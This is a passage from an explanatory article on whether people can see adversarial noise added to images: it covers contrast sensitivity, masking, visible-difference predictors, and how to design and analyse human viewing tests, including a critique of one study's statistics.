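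The test also favors the smooth attack, because Zhang and colleagues designed the magnification to expose noise that breaks the local smoothness of a photograph and designed the attack to preserve that smoothness. The result therefore mainly confirms that the attack works as designed. The magnification formula doesn't account for viewing distance, screen brightness or how well people see fine patterns, so it can't establish whether a person would notice the noise. Noise that appears under magnification may still be invisible in the ordinary picture. Zhang and colleagues also note that an algorithm might find statistical traces of noise that a person misses.

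### Whether the noise contains anything recognisable

Amplified noise usually looks random, and researchers disagree about whether it is meaningful. Elsayed and colleagues write that people "cannot recognize any meaningful structure" in the panda's noise when it is magnified, but they report no test of this. *Through a Steerable Lens* (2025), a paper on explaining what classifiers respond to, calls adversarial perturbations typically "semantically uninformative". In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021), by contrast, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues accept that the noise looks random to people but report finding human-meaningful patterns in it.

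Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether people can recognise anything in adversarial perturbations. They suspected that a perturbation generated from a single network contains fragments of recognisable features, hidden by noise specific to that network. Averaging perturbations from many networks should then keep what they share and cancel much of the rest. For example, if a shared pattern of strength 1 lies under independent noise of strength 5, averaging over 270 networks leaves the pattern at 1 and divides the noise by √270, to about 0.3.

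Menn and colleagues took 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes such as ambulance, lemon and great white shark. They made ten copies of each photograph with slight random noise and attacked every copy on each of 270 networks, with a limit of about 5 levels. They then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph into one. The attacks only had to make the networks give any wrong answer, and the average looked like a faint negative of the object. Adding it to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. Menn and colleagues call this the "masking effect", which is unrelated to masking by a busy background. For display, they reversed the sign of the average perturbation and rescaled its colours to match the mean and spread of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

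Twelve people labelled each set of 50 pictures, choosing from the 20 classes. After Menn and colleagues dropped the best and worst scores in each set, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. People could usually name the object from the averaged noise alone.

Participants saw only averaged noise from one iterative attack. Menn and colleagues compared it with noise from a single network by testing VGG-16, a classifier that was not used to make the noise. VGG-16 identified 5.5% of the single-network pictures, which is about chance, and 56% of the averaged ones. This supports their explanation, but VGG-16 did much worse than people on the averaged pictures, so people might also see something in single-network noise that VGG-16 did not detect.

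The result is compatible with what Elsayed and colleagues say about the panda. The panda's noise came from one step of an attack on one network and was not averaged with any other noise, so it may contain a shared pattern that is too weak to recognise.

Recognisable features are only part of what fools a network. Menn and colleagues converted both kinds of noise to the same size and added them to the photographs. Averaged noise cut the mean accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Noise made on one of them, ResNet-50, left the other three with a mean accuracy of 63.3%. But the single-network noise worked better on ResNet-50 itself, where accuracy was 0%, compared with 13% for the averaged noise. Evidently, noise that is specific to a network can fool that network completely, and averaging removes much of this noise.

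*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) called human-recognisable information the "key conspirator" behind the wrong answers. The 2023 version allows for other causes but still describes the recognisable features as critical. Part of the case is an experiment that kept the noise only inside the object's outline or only outside it. Noise inside cut average accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, while noise outside cut it only to between 61% and 69%, although the objects covered less area than the backgrounds. The experiment shows that the location of the noise matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of features people can recognise from the effect of other noise in the same place.

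How much structure appears depends on the picture and the attack. For handwritten digits, Menn and colleagues saw recognisable features even in noise from a single network. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) describes digit noise that made little sense on its own when amplified tenfold. The same amplified noise, added to the digits, erased a corner of a 2 to leave a 7 and extended a 3 into an 8. The noise made sense only alongside the original strokes, which a difference image leaves out.

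The noise can also be more readable when the attacked network was trained to withstand attacks, but not always. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that, on such networks, some attacks produced changes that looked meaningful and another produced changes that looked like noise. These are the authors' own judgements.

A recognisable shape in a difference image can also be a side effect of clipping pixel values at black and white, which leaves a faint negative of the photograph's brightest and darkest areas in the noise. Menn and colleagues left their altered images unclipped for this reason. They show that clipping made the noise from a photograph of a lemon look more like the lemon. Anyone who makes a difference image by subtracting saved files can't avoid this effect. Some attacks also build the noise from the photograph itself. *Almost for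 Free* (2026) uses optimised image filters, which produce a perturbation that keeps the input's structure but not its colour.

Clipping may explain why the amplified noise in the X-ray study is concentrated in "anatomically informative regions", as Gabriel and Yusuf report. They take this concentration as the reason the attack works. If they used the sign formula they quote, though, the attack moves nearly every pixel by the same amount. Clipping would then remove every downward change in the black areas around the body, so the noise would look weaker there regardless of what the network had learned about anatomy.

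## Predicting whether a pixel change will be visible

Noise of one level has a contrast of 1.7% on mid-grey, and noise of eight levels has 13.5%. Whether a person can see such noise depends mainly on how fine it looks from where they sit and on what surrounds it. Vision scientists have measured both effects, and their results allow a rough prediction for a particular screen, viewing distance and picture.

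### The contrast sensitivity function

The usual test pattern is a set of stripes whose luminance varies as a sine wave. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the viewer's visual field. At arm's length, a degree is about a centimetre wide. The experimenter varies the contrast to find the lowest level at which an observer can detect the stripes. This level is the threshold, and its reciprocal is the contrast sensitivity, so a threshold of 0.5% means a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function gives the sensitivity at each spatial frequency.

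Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier analysis to the visibility of gratings*, credit Schade with the first measurement in 1956. Campbell and Robson served as their own subjects and adjusted stripes on a cathode-ray screen until they could barely see them. With a patch of stripes two degrees wide, sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell for coarser and finer stripes. A patch ten degrees wide made the coarse stripes much easier to see.

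*castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), which fitted one set of formulas to 18 sets of measurements, is a more convenient source of numerical values than any single experiment. The formulas account for frequency, luminance, colour, flicker, the pattern's size and its distance from the point of gaze. For steady grey stripes filling a square about six degrees wide, on a background of 100 candelas per square metre, the formulas give the lowest contrast threshold, about 0.27%, near 2 cycles per degree. That is a sixth of the contrast of one-level noise. The threshold rises to about 0.7% at 8 cycles per degree, 2.3% at 16 and 12% at 32, where the measurements end.

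People can see patterns somewhat finer than that. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) tried to find the screen resolution above which people notice no further improvement. They tested 18 viewers aged 13 to 46, according to ScienceAlert. A short news item, *How many pixels can the human eye actually see?* (Sharma, 2025), gives their limit for black-and-white patterns as 94 pixels per degree. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so this is 47 cycles per degree. Some people see finer detail than the average viewer, and the University of Cambridge mentions designing displays for 95% of people instead.

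### Pixels per degree

To use these thresholds, one has to know how large a pixel looks. If a pixel is p millimetres wide and the viewer's eye is D millimetres away, then:

pixels per degree = 1 / (2 · arctan(p / 2D))

with the angle in degrees. Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues (2024), in *ColorVideoVDP*, give an equivalent formula that starts from the width of the screen. For ordinary distances D/(57.3p) is accurate enough. A monitor with 0.25 mm pixels at 60 cm shows 600/(57.3 × 0.25), or about 42 pixels per degree. Vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately raised and lowered, therefore have a frequency of about 21 cycles per degree.

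Many classifiers work on images only 32 pixels wide, which authors usually enlarge for display. If such an image is enlarged eightfold by copying pixels, each original pixel covers eight screen pixels in width, and stripes one original pixel wide fall to 2.6 cycles per degree, close to the frequency where human vision is most sensitive. On a phone with 0.055 mm pixels held at 30 cm, there are about 95 pixels per degree, so stripes one screen pixel wide rise to about 48 cycles per degree, near the limit of what people can see.

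These stripes have hard edges, which makes them slightly easier to see than smooth ones. A hard-edged pattern is the sum of a main smooth wave, which has the same frequency as the stripes, and weaker waves at three, five, seven times that frequency, and so on. The main wave has 4/π, or 1.27, times the contrast of the hard-edged stripes. Campbell and Robson reasoned that fine stripes become visible when the main wave alone has enough contrast to be seen, because the eye is much less sensitive to the others. In one of their experiments, hard-edged stripes were 1.28 times easier to see than smooth ones, close to the predicted 1.27.

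| How the stripes appear | Cycles per degree | Threshold, smooth | Threshold, hard-edged | ±1 level (1.7%) | ±8 levels (13.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-pixel image enlarged eightfold, monitor at 60 cm | 2.6 | 0.27% | 0.21% | 8 times threshold | 60 times threshold |
| Image at its own size, monitor at 60 cm | 21 | 4% | 3.3% | Half of threshold | 4 times threshold |
| Image at its own size, phone at 30 cm | 48 | 37% | 29% | A seventeenth of threshold | Half of threshold |

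The same change of one level is easy to see on the enlarged image but far too faint to see on the phone. The phone's threshold is the least certain, because calculating it requires using the formulas beyond the measured range. The formulas give a limit of sight of about 66 cycles per degree, well above the reported 47, so the real threshold on the phone may be higher than 37%.

The viewer's distance matters as much as the device. On the monitor, one-level stripes reach threshold when the viewer moves from 60 cm to about 45 cm, and at 30 cm they have twice the threshold contrast. Eight-level stripes fall below threshold when the viewer is a little over a metre away. Software can also change the size of an image pixel. At their usual settings, many high-resolution screens show each image pixel as two by two screen pixels, which halves the frequency. Zooming to 200% also halves it.

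A background of 100 candelas per square metre is also fairly bright for mid-grey, because it requires a screen whose white is about 460. If white is 100, mid-grey is about 22, and the threshold for smooth stripes at 21 cycles per degree roughly doubles, to 8%. Eight-level stripes would then have about twice the threshold contrast instead of four times. The threshold at 2.6 cycles per degree rises much less, from 0.27% to about 0.33%.

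All these thresholds are for stripes at the point of gaze. Sensitivity decreases with distance from that point, and it decreases fastest for fine patterns. For stripes at 21 cycles per degree, *castleCSF* gives a threshold about seven times higher two degrees away, which is 2 cm on a monitor viewed from 60 cm. Someone looking at a face in the middle of a photograph may therefore miss fine noise in the corner that they would see if they looked straight at it.

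### Brightness noise and colour noise

The eye compares signals from three kinds of light-sensitive cells. *castleCSF* combines these signals into one brightness channel and two colour channels, one for red against green and one for yellow against violet. Each channel has its own contrast sensitivity function. Brightness sensitivity is lower for very coarse patterns than for medium ones, but colour sensitivity stays high for coarse patterns and declines for finer ones.

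People also see less fine detail in colour than in brightness. Ashraf and colleagues quote an estimate by Mullen that the red-green channel alone can resolve patterns only up to about 12 cycles per degree. Single-pixel noise on the monitor reaches 21 cycles per degree. If the finest part of that noise changes only the balance of red and green, not the brightness, the colours blend and the surface looks even. On the enlarged 32-pixel image, the same noise would appear as coloured squares.

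Stripes of ±8 levels in only the blue values hardly change the luminance. When the brightness and colour channels are combined as *castleCSF* prescribes, these stripes reach roughly half the visibility threshold at 21 cycles per degree and nearly five times the threshold at 2.6 cycles per degree. The same change in green affects the luminance far more, so people should see it at both frequencies.

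Adversarial noise usually mixes changes in colour with changes in brightness. If the red, green and blue values each move up or down by 8 levels at random, the brightness noise is about three quarters as strong as if all three had moved together. At a normal viewing distance, people may therefore see fine coloured speckle mostly as variation in brightness.

This mixing probably also explains why Sharma's item gives the limit for red-green patterns as 89 pixels per degree, or about 44 cycles, far above Mullen's 12. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf and colleagues discuss a similar gap in older data. The experimenters had not adjusted the colours to each observer, so the nominally red-green stripes probably contained some brightness contrast, which people could detect even when they could no longer resolve the colours. Adjusting the colours for an average observer would not remove this contrast for everyone.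 In *Variations in human optics explain idiosyncratic patterns in the red-green spatial contrast*, Oh, Hong and colleagues (2025) attribute individual differences in red-green sensitivity to the optics of people's eyes.

### Why random-looking noise is harder to predict

Stripes have one main frequency, so one threshold is enough to predict whether they will be visible. Adversarial noise contains many frequencies, and its visibility depends on how the pixel changes are arranged as well as their size. Suppose every pixel on the 42-pixels-per-degree monitor moves up or down by 8 levels. If the changes form vertical stripes, their contrast is four times the threshold. A checkerboard of the same changes consists of two crossing sets of finer diagonal stripes, at about 30 cycles per degree, each with a contrast of about 11%. The threshold at that frequency is close to 10%, so the checkerboard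 is barely visible, if at all.

If the changes are random, some neighbouring pixels shift in the same direction by chance and form faint blotches much larger than a pixel. The energy of the noise (the sum of the squared changes) is spread evenly over all the frequencies that the pixels can show, including the low ones, where people see best. The stripes and the checkerboard have no energy at those low frequencies.

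Campbell and Robson concluded that the visual system contains separate mechanisms, or channels, each sensitive to a limited range of frequencies. This suggests a way to estimate the visibility of random noise. Suppose that one channel responds to frequencies from 2.8 to 5.7 cycles per degree, an octave (a doubling) around 4. About 4% of the noise's energy falls in this range. A pattern's strength is proportional to the square root of its energy, so the channel receives about 21% of the original 8 levels, which is 1.7 levels, or a contrast of 2.8% on mid-grey.

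The contrast threshold for stripes at 4 cycles per degree is about 0.33%. Random noise of ±8 levels should be visible on a plain grey area, because its contrast in this frequency range alone is more than eight times the threshold. For noise of ±1 level, the same calculation gives a contrast of 0.35%, which is too close to the threshold to predict whether the noise would be visible.

The result depends on how wide a range the channel covers. *Contrast masking in human vision* (Legge and Foley, 1980) lists estimates from 0.4 to 2 octaves, obtained by different methods. With those widths, the channel would receive between 1.0 and 2.6 of the 8 levels. Contrast thresholds for stripes also come from observers who knew what pattern to look for, whereas a person looking at random blotches does not.

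The eye also pools faint signals over an area. Legge and Foley's three observers needed a contrast of about 0.5% to detect stripes of 2 cycles per degree in a patch 0.75 degrees wide, but only 0.28% to 0.31% in a patch 6 degrees wide, which agrees well with the formulas of *castleCSF*. In *castleCSF*, the benefit of a larger area levels off at around 11 square degrees for stripes of 2.6 cycles per degree, but at around 0.2 square degrees for stripes of 21 cycles per degree. A large picture therefore makes the coarse part of the noise easier to see but barely helps with the finest part.

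Adversarial noise isn't truly random. An attack may leave changes that are smoother or more clustered than random ones, which moves energy towards lower frequencies. To predict whether a particular attack will be visible, it is better to calculate the energy in each frequency range from the difference between the saved original and altered files than to assume the energy is spread evenly.

### Masking

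Legge and Foley measured how well people see faint stripes on a patterned background, rather than the plain ones described so far. In each trial, an observer saw two brief exposures, both containing the same background stripes, called the masker. One exposure also contained faint stripes of 2 cycles per degree, and the observer had to say which one. The experimenters varied the contrast of the faint stripes to find the level at which observers were right about 79% of the time. They repeated this with maskers of seven frequencies, from 1 to 4 cycles per degree, and with masker contrasts from 0.05% to 51.2%.

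Very faint maskers had little effect. Somewhat stronger ones made the added stripes *easier* to see. Once the masker's contrast was above about 3%, the threshold rose steadily, and for the wide patches Legge and Foley describe the rise with:

C_t = (k · C)^0.62

Here C is the contrast of the masker and C_t is the threshold for the added stripes, both as fractions. The constant k depends on the masker's frequency and is largest, at 0.0152, when the frequencies match. A matching masker with a contrast of 0.512 gives a threshold of (0.0152 × 0.512)^0.62 = 0.049, or about 5%, compared with 0.3% on a plain background. The threshold is about 2.5% if the masker is twice as fine as the added stripes and about 1.6% if it is twice as coarse, so detail hides noise best when the two are similar in scale.

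*Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking* (Watson and Solomon, 1997) describes how a background pattern can hide a small change. Its model uses channels that respond to particular frequencies and orientations, and divides each channel's response by a pooled measure of the activity in other channels. A strong background pattern makes this divisor large, so a small added pattern changes the response very little.

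This is why the same noise can be visible in the sky and invisible in foliage. Random noise of ±8 levels has a contrast of about 2.8% around 4 cycles per degree. The threshold in a plain patch of sky is about 0.3%, so the noise should look like grain there. If the leaves have a contrast of about 50% at the same scale, and masking works at that scale as it does at 2 cycles per degree, the threshold is near 5% and the noise in that range is invisible. Noise of ±16 levels would have a contrast of about 5.5% and might be visible even in the leaves.

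The noise would still be about six times the visibility threshold on a light sky (level 200), where a one-level change has less contrast than on mid-grey. A photograph of foliage may also contain smooth shadows, gaps or out-of-focus areas with little detail to hide the noise. The picture's average contrast is therefore a poor guide to visibility, and a claim that nobody can see the noise needs to be checked on the plainest patch.

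In one example from *castleCSF*, Ashraf and colleagues reduced the colour resolution of a photograph, as image and video compression often does. The predicted damage was greatest where there was no brightness contrast, such as in lettering that differed from the sky only in colour.

### Visible-difference predictors

A visible-difference predictor does these calculations for a whole image. The user supplies the original, the altered version and a description of the screen and viewing conditions. ColorVideoVDP, one such predictor, converts pixel levels into emitted light and adds the room light reflected by the screen. It then separates both pictures into brightness and colour channels and into ranges of spatial frequency. For each channel and range, it uses *castleCSF* and a model of masking to estimate how different the two pictures look. It combines these estimates into one quality score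 and a map of where the pictures differ.

A visibility predictor can give different results for a picture on a phone and the same picture enlarged on a monitor. Common measures of image difference such as SSIM and LPIPS can't, because they don't take the screen into account. The predictor also models masking in leaves and sky, so the user doesn't have to guess their contrast.

ColorVideoVDP's weak point is the range of distortions it was trained on. Mantiuk and colleagues used ratings of common streaming faults, such as compression and rescaling, and of eight kinds of display fault, but they don't list adversarial noise. They argue that models built on measurements of human vision extend more easily to new conditions, which is plausible for a new screen size or brightness. Good scores on compressed video don't show that this also holds for noise computed to fool a classifier, so that would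 need to be tested separately.

The metric's score is in units of "just-objectionable difference", so it measures loss of quality rather than the chance that someone detects a change. Mantiuk and colleagues also say that they did not train the metric to produce accurate maps, and that it does not account for eye movements, glare inside the eye or which parts of a picture attract attention. A map can therefore suggest where to look for a visible change, such as a faint patch in the sky, but it can't establish whether people would detect it.

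Researchers can check the parts of such a model separately. HDR-VDP's *Metric fitting results* compares an earlier predictor, HDR-VDP-2, with masking thresholds that Foley published in 1994. The test images contain a small striped patch on a striped masker, and the thresholds come from a single observer. Agreement with these thresholds supports the masking formula, but predicting whether people will see adversarial noise in a photograph is much harder.

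### Clear cases and close calls

The reliability of a prediction depends on how much thresholds vary. *castleCSF* puts the normal variation between observers at 3.0 to 3.9 decibels, a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. Measurements also vary between laboratories. To fit all 18 sets of measurements with one model, *castleCSF* multiplies the sensitivities by a separate factor for each set, and the University of Cambridge's *castleCSF fitting report* shows factors from 0.57 to 1.6. Given this variation, a result between about a third of the threshold and three times the threshold is best treated as undecided.

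Noise of ±8 levels is easily visible on a 32-pixel image enlarged eightfold. If the noise formed regular stripes, its contrast would be 60 times the threshold on a plain area and about three times the threshold on a background with 50% contrast at the same scale. A caption that calls such noise invisible at that size is wrong for anyone with ordinary eyesight, unless the changes fall only where the picture hides them. Single-pixel noise of ±1 level on the phone is just as clearly invisible.

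Other cases are harder to predict, and only a viewing test can settle them. Eight-level stripes on the phone have half the threshold contrast, but doubling the picture's size without smoothing puts them at about three times the threshold. Random noise of ±1 level on a plain grey area is near the threshold on the monitor, so one person may see it while another at the same desk does not. For noise of 4 or 8 levels spread over an ordinary photograph, visibility depends on the plainest patches, the frequencies in the noise and how well the masking formula carries over from stripes to leaves or skin.

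## Testing visibility with human observers

In a viewing test, people look at altered and unaltered images, and the experimenter counts how often they tell the two apart. The result depends not only on the noise but also on the question asked, whether people can see the original, how long they may look and what they answer when they aren't sure. People can therefore notice the noise in one test and miss the same noise in another.

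### Tasks and the claims they test

In an adjustment task, an observer turns up the strength of the noise until it just shows. Campbell and Robson measured the visibility of stripes this way. If the original is also on the screen, the threshold is the strength at which the observer can first tell the two images apart. The task is quick, but observers decide for themselves what "just shows" means. Someone who waits to be certain will set a higher threshold than someone with the same eyesight who stops at the first hint. A weakened perturbation may also no longer fool the classifier, so the threshold measures the visibility of the pattern, not necessarily of a working attack.

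A staircase avoids the problem of personal standards because the observer has to pick the altered image from a pair, and the computer chooses the next strength from the answers so far. *Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices* (2018) uses a staircase for video, where the quality level moves up and down until it settles. For noise, the computer could lower the strength after two correct answers in a row and raise it after every mistake. The strength then settles where the observer gives two correct answers in a row half the time. If p is the chance of one correct answer, p² = 0.5 and p is 71%. Requiring three in a row gives 79%, the level used in Legge and Foley's masking experiments.

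In a same-or-different task, the observer sees two images and says whether they differ. Some pairs must be identical, or a person who always answers "different" would get a perfect score. This directly tests whether people can tell the images apart. When the images are side by side, people have to remember one while looking at the other. If the images alternate in the same place, a change shows up as a flicker. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) lets observers switch between versions in the same place because existing methods are poor at revealing subtle differences. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) adds zoom and amplification to the flicker, which helps to rank very similar images but no longer measures whether people can see the difference at its true strength.

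Switching between versions is the right test for a claim that nobody can tell two images apart. It is too strict for most other claims, since people rarely have the original to compare. *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (2025) likewise says that picture quality tests that show the reference can be more sensitive but don't resemble ordinary viewing.

Researchers can test whether people notice the noise by showing them one image at a time and asking whether it has been altered, or how altered it looks. Fazlija and colleagues use a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", which separates mild suspicion from certainty. People use such scales differently, so the useful measure is the difference between the average ratings of altered and unaltered images.

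Asking people to pick the altered image from a pair can test either claim. If the other image is the original, the task tests whether the two are indistinguishable, and if it is a different photograph, whether the noise goes unnoticed. *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024) reports that people detect small quality differences better when they compare pairs than when they rate images, and that changes in viewing conditions affect pair comparisons less.

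The wording of the question also matters. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) presents an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values. In its human test, people saw an altered image beside its original and chose the more realistic one. A person can see a clear difference between two pictures and still find both realistic, so this test is weaker evidence that the images are indistinguishable than the side-by-side layout suggests.

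None of these tasks is a good test of whether people would find the noise suspicious, because asking about alterations makes them suspicious. A better test would give people an ordinary job, such as sorting photographs, and ask only afterwards whether anything seemed odd. Testing whether a picture is still recognisable requires asking people to name what it shows.

| Task | Claim it tests | What can shift the result |
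|---|---|---|
| Adjust the noise beside the original | Indistinguishable | How sure observers want to be |
| Same or different | Indistinguishable | Readiness to say "different", layout |
| One image, altered or not | Unnoticed | Readiness to say "altered", training |
| Choose the altered one of two | Indistinguishable beside its original, unnoticed beside another photograph | Favouring one side when unsure |
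| Rate how altered one image looks | Unnoticed | How people use the scale |
| Ordinary job, questions afterwards | Unsuspicious | Where the job directs attention |
| Name the object | Recognisable | Choice of names, a "cannot tell" button |

### Hits, false alarms and d′

If people call 42% of altered images "altered", they may see the noise quite often or not at all, depending on how many *unaltered* images they also call "altered". Calling an altered image "altered" is a hit, and calling an unaltered image "altered" is a false alarm.

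The usual way to combine the two rates comes from signal detection theory. Every image gives the observer some impression of having been altered, and this impression varies from image to image and moment to moment in a bell curve. Noise that people can see shifts the curve upwards. The observer answers "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* defines sensitivity, d′, as the difference between the average impression with and without a signal. In units of the curve's standard deviation:

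d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the observer can't tell the images apart. These invented results show why the false alarms matter:

| Observer (invented) | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 40% | 0.05 |
| B | 42% | 5% | 1.4 |
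| C | 90% | 44% | 1.4 |

Observers A and B have the same detection rate, but A is guessing and B can often see the noise. C sees the noise no better than B but is more willing to say "altered", so C's detection rate is more than double B's. A detection rate is therefore weak evidence of visibility without a false-alarm rate.

*Illusory Attacks* (2022) gives a real example, using videos instead of pictures. Ten people watched an introductory video of a system, then marked later videos as "correct" or "false" depending on whether they seemed to show the same system. They marked 32.4% of the videos altered by the new attack as false, but also 34.2% of the unaltered videos. So d′ is about zero, and the 32.4% isn't evidence that they could detect the attack. For two older attacks, they marked more than 80% of the videos as false.

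A false-alarm rate is more reliable when it is based on more unaltered images. A sensible mix is half altered and half unaltered. If someone raises no false alarms, the formula gives no finite value, because z(0%) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of unaltered images, so no false alarms in 50 images becomes 0.5/51, or about 1%.

Observers with the same sensitivity (d′) score different percentages on different tasks, so those percentages can't be compared directly. Under the standard models, an unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 is right 76% of the time when choosing the altered one of two images and 69% when judging single images. In a same-or-different task with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, that observer's best possible score is about 56%, because the observer must notice a difference without knowing which way it goes.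 The R Project, which maintains a free statistics language, documents separate models for converting each task's results into d′.

### Why finding no difference proves little

If people choose the altered image in 12 of 20 pairs, a standard test finds no significant difference from guessing, but this doesn't show that the noise is invisible. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the result is consistent both with pure guessing and with people seeing the noise in most pairs. *Illusory Attacks* had only ten participants, so its failure to find a difference likewise doesn't show that there was none.

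For a proportion near 50%, the interval's margin is ±1.96 · √(0.25/n), where n is the number of judgements. A margin of ±5 percentage points therefore requires about 384 judgements. Halving the margin requires four times as many, about 1,537.

This calculation assumes that the judgements are independent, but judgements by the same person usually aren't, because some people have sharper eyes or sit closer to the screen. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of judgements is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 26 people, 30 judgements each and a hypothetical ρ of 0.1, the 780 judgements are equivalent to about 200 independent ones, and the margin grows from ±3.5 to about ±7 points. Repeated judgements of the same photograph cause a similar problem. Recruiting more people and using more photographs is usually better than asking each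 person for more answers.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the true difference is too small to matter. The experimenter decides in advance how small that is. For a choice between two images, the limits might be 45% and 55% correct. The lower limit is needed because people who keep picking the wrong image can also tell the two apart. One test must rule out a true rate below 45%, and another must rule out a true rate above 55%. In practice, the 90% confidence interval has to fit between the limits.

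With 384 independent judgements, the 90% interval extends 4.2 points on either side of the observed rate. The result passes only if the whole interval is within 5 points of 50%, so the observed rate must be within 0.8 points of 50%. Completely invisible noise would pass about a quarter of the time. About 860 judgements would raise this to 80%.

The choice of limits should be justified. A rate of 55% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.18, which is a small effect for casual viewing but might matter if thousands of people inspect the image. Fazlija and colleagues allow average ratings to differ by 0.2 on a scale from −2 to +2. They based this limit on how much the average ratings of real images varied between simulated samples of participants. That variation measures how steady the ratings are, but not how much visible noise is acceptable.

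*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* shows how a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can disagree. In 2,740 answers from 93 people, the altered image was chosen as more realistic 47.01% of the time, with a margin of 1.96 points. If that margin is a 95% interval, it runs from about 45.1% to 49.0%. That range excludes 50%, so people slightly preferred the originals, but it also lies between 45% and 55%, so the images pass an equivalence test with those limits. The paper's phrase "almost indistinguishable" is reasonable for the average, though people were judging realism.

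The alteration may be obvious in some images even if people rarely notice it on average. People preferred the original about 53% of the time. The difference could be faint in every image, or everyone could have seen it in 6% of the images and guessed on the rest, since 0.06 × 100% + 0.94 × 50% = 53%. About five answers per image are too few to distinguish these cases well. Showing that the change is invisible in every image would require many more answers for the images where it is most likely to be visible, such as photographs with large areas of plain sky.

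### A third answer for people who aren't sure

In a two-choice task, people who see no difference have to guess, and they don't pick each side equally often. If the altered image is on the left in 70% of trials, someone who always guesses left will score 70% without seeing any difference. Placing the altered image on each side equally often removes this advantage, but the results still include both guesses and answers based on a difference people saw.

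García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue for giving observers "undecided" as a third answer. In their simulations, data with three answers gave more accurate estimates of sensitivity than two-choice or same-or-different data. *Boosted Triplet Comparisons* also offered "not sure", partly because an earlier test of image compression had found that this option reduced stress and fatigue.

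Their model of how people guess fitted worse than standard signal detection theory in nearly every case when *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared the two on data from a task with two answers. This counts against the idea that people guess whenever the evidence falls in a zone of uncertainty. It doesn't settle whether a third button is useful, because the participants didn't have one.

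A third answer does need its own analysis. Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, describe a model with two unknowns: the sensitivity d′, and a second number for how large a difference must seem before the person commits to an answer. If C is the share of all answers that pick the altered image and W is the share that pick the original by mistake, then:

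d′ = (z(C) − z(W)) / √2

The remaining answers are "no difference", and they don't count as right or wrong. The estimate of d′ depends on both C and W. A free function that Christensen documents in *twoAC {sensR}* takes the three counts and returns d′ with a confidence interval, and it can test for a difference or for similarity.

### What the h-space study found

The viewing test in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* shows what can go wrong without this analysis. The paper's method adds noise to photographs of faces so that image generators can't learn to imitate the person. In the test, 26 volunteers each judged 30 pairs of photographs at each of three noise limits (4, 8 and 16 levels), giving 780 answers per limit. For each pair, they had to pick the altered photograph or say that both were the same.

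| Noise limit | Correct | Wrong image or "same" | Published Z-score | Lowest d′ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 35.0% | 65.0% | −0.39 | 0, or no detection |
| 8 levels | 60.8% | 39.2% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 16 levels | 88.3% | 11.7% | 1.23 | 1.7 |

The values in the last column are not in the study. They come from the formula for three answers, assuming that nobody answered "same" and every error was a wrong pick, which is the assumption least favourable to detection.

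At 16 levels, people could clearly see the noise. At 8 levels, they scored 60.8%, which the paper fairly describes as a threshold with partial detection. People who see nothing can't expect to score above 50%, however they divide their answers, and 60.8% is above that even with a wider margin of ±7 points to allow for repeated judgements by the same people.

The paper makes its strongest claim at 4 levels, where it calls 35% correct "statistically identical to random chance for this 3-choice task" and concludes that people can't distinguish the images. But every pair contained one altered image, so "same" was always wrong. An honest observer who saw no difference would answer "same" every time and score 0%, not 33%. Someone who saw no difference but never chose "same" would score about 50% by guessing. A third is the right baseline only if people who see no difference choose "same" a third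 of the time, and there is no reason to expect exactly that.

The missing information is how the 65% of errors divide between "same" and the wrong image. The paper gives only the total. These invented divisions would all produce the published score:

| Correct | Wrong image | "Same" | Correct among those who picked an image | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| 35% | 15% | 50% | 70% | 0.46 |
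| 35% | 5% | 60% | 88% | 0.89 |

In the first row, nobody can see the noise. In the last row, people usually say "same" but are nearly always right when they do pick an image, so they see the noise in some of the pairs. They would be right about 74% of the time if they had to pick an image for every pair. The published figures don't show which of these cases is true, so the result at 4 levels is compatible with invisible noise but isn't evidence for it.

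The Z-scores don't help. They are close to the values from applying z directly to the percentage correct (−0.39, 0.27 and 1.19). Chance is 50% on that scale, so the paper uses different baselines for its Z-scores and its accuracy. A negative score would normally mean that people tended to mistake the original for the altered image, but here it may mean only that many of them answered "same". The paper also takes the small spread of scores between volunteers as a consensus that no difference was visible, but the spread would also be small if all 26 people noticed the noise in about a third of the pairs.

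Publishing the three counts would fix most of this, and anyone with the raw answers could do it in a few minutes. Adding some pairs of identical photographs would also show how often people pick an image when there is no difference between the two.

### The "cannot tell" button

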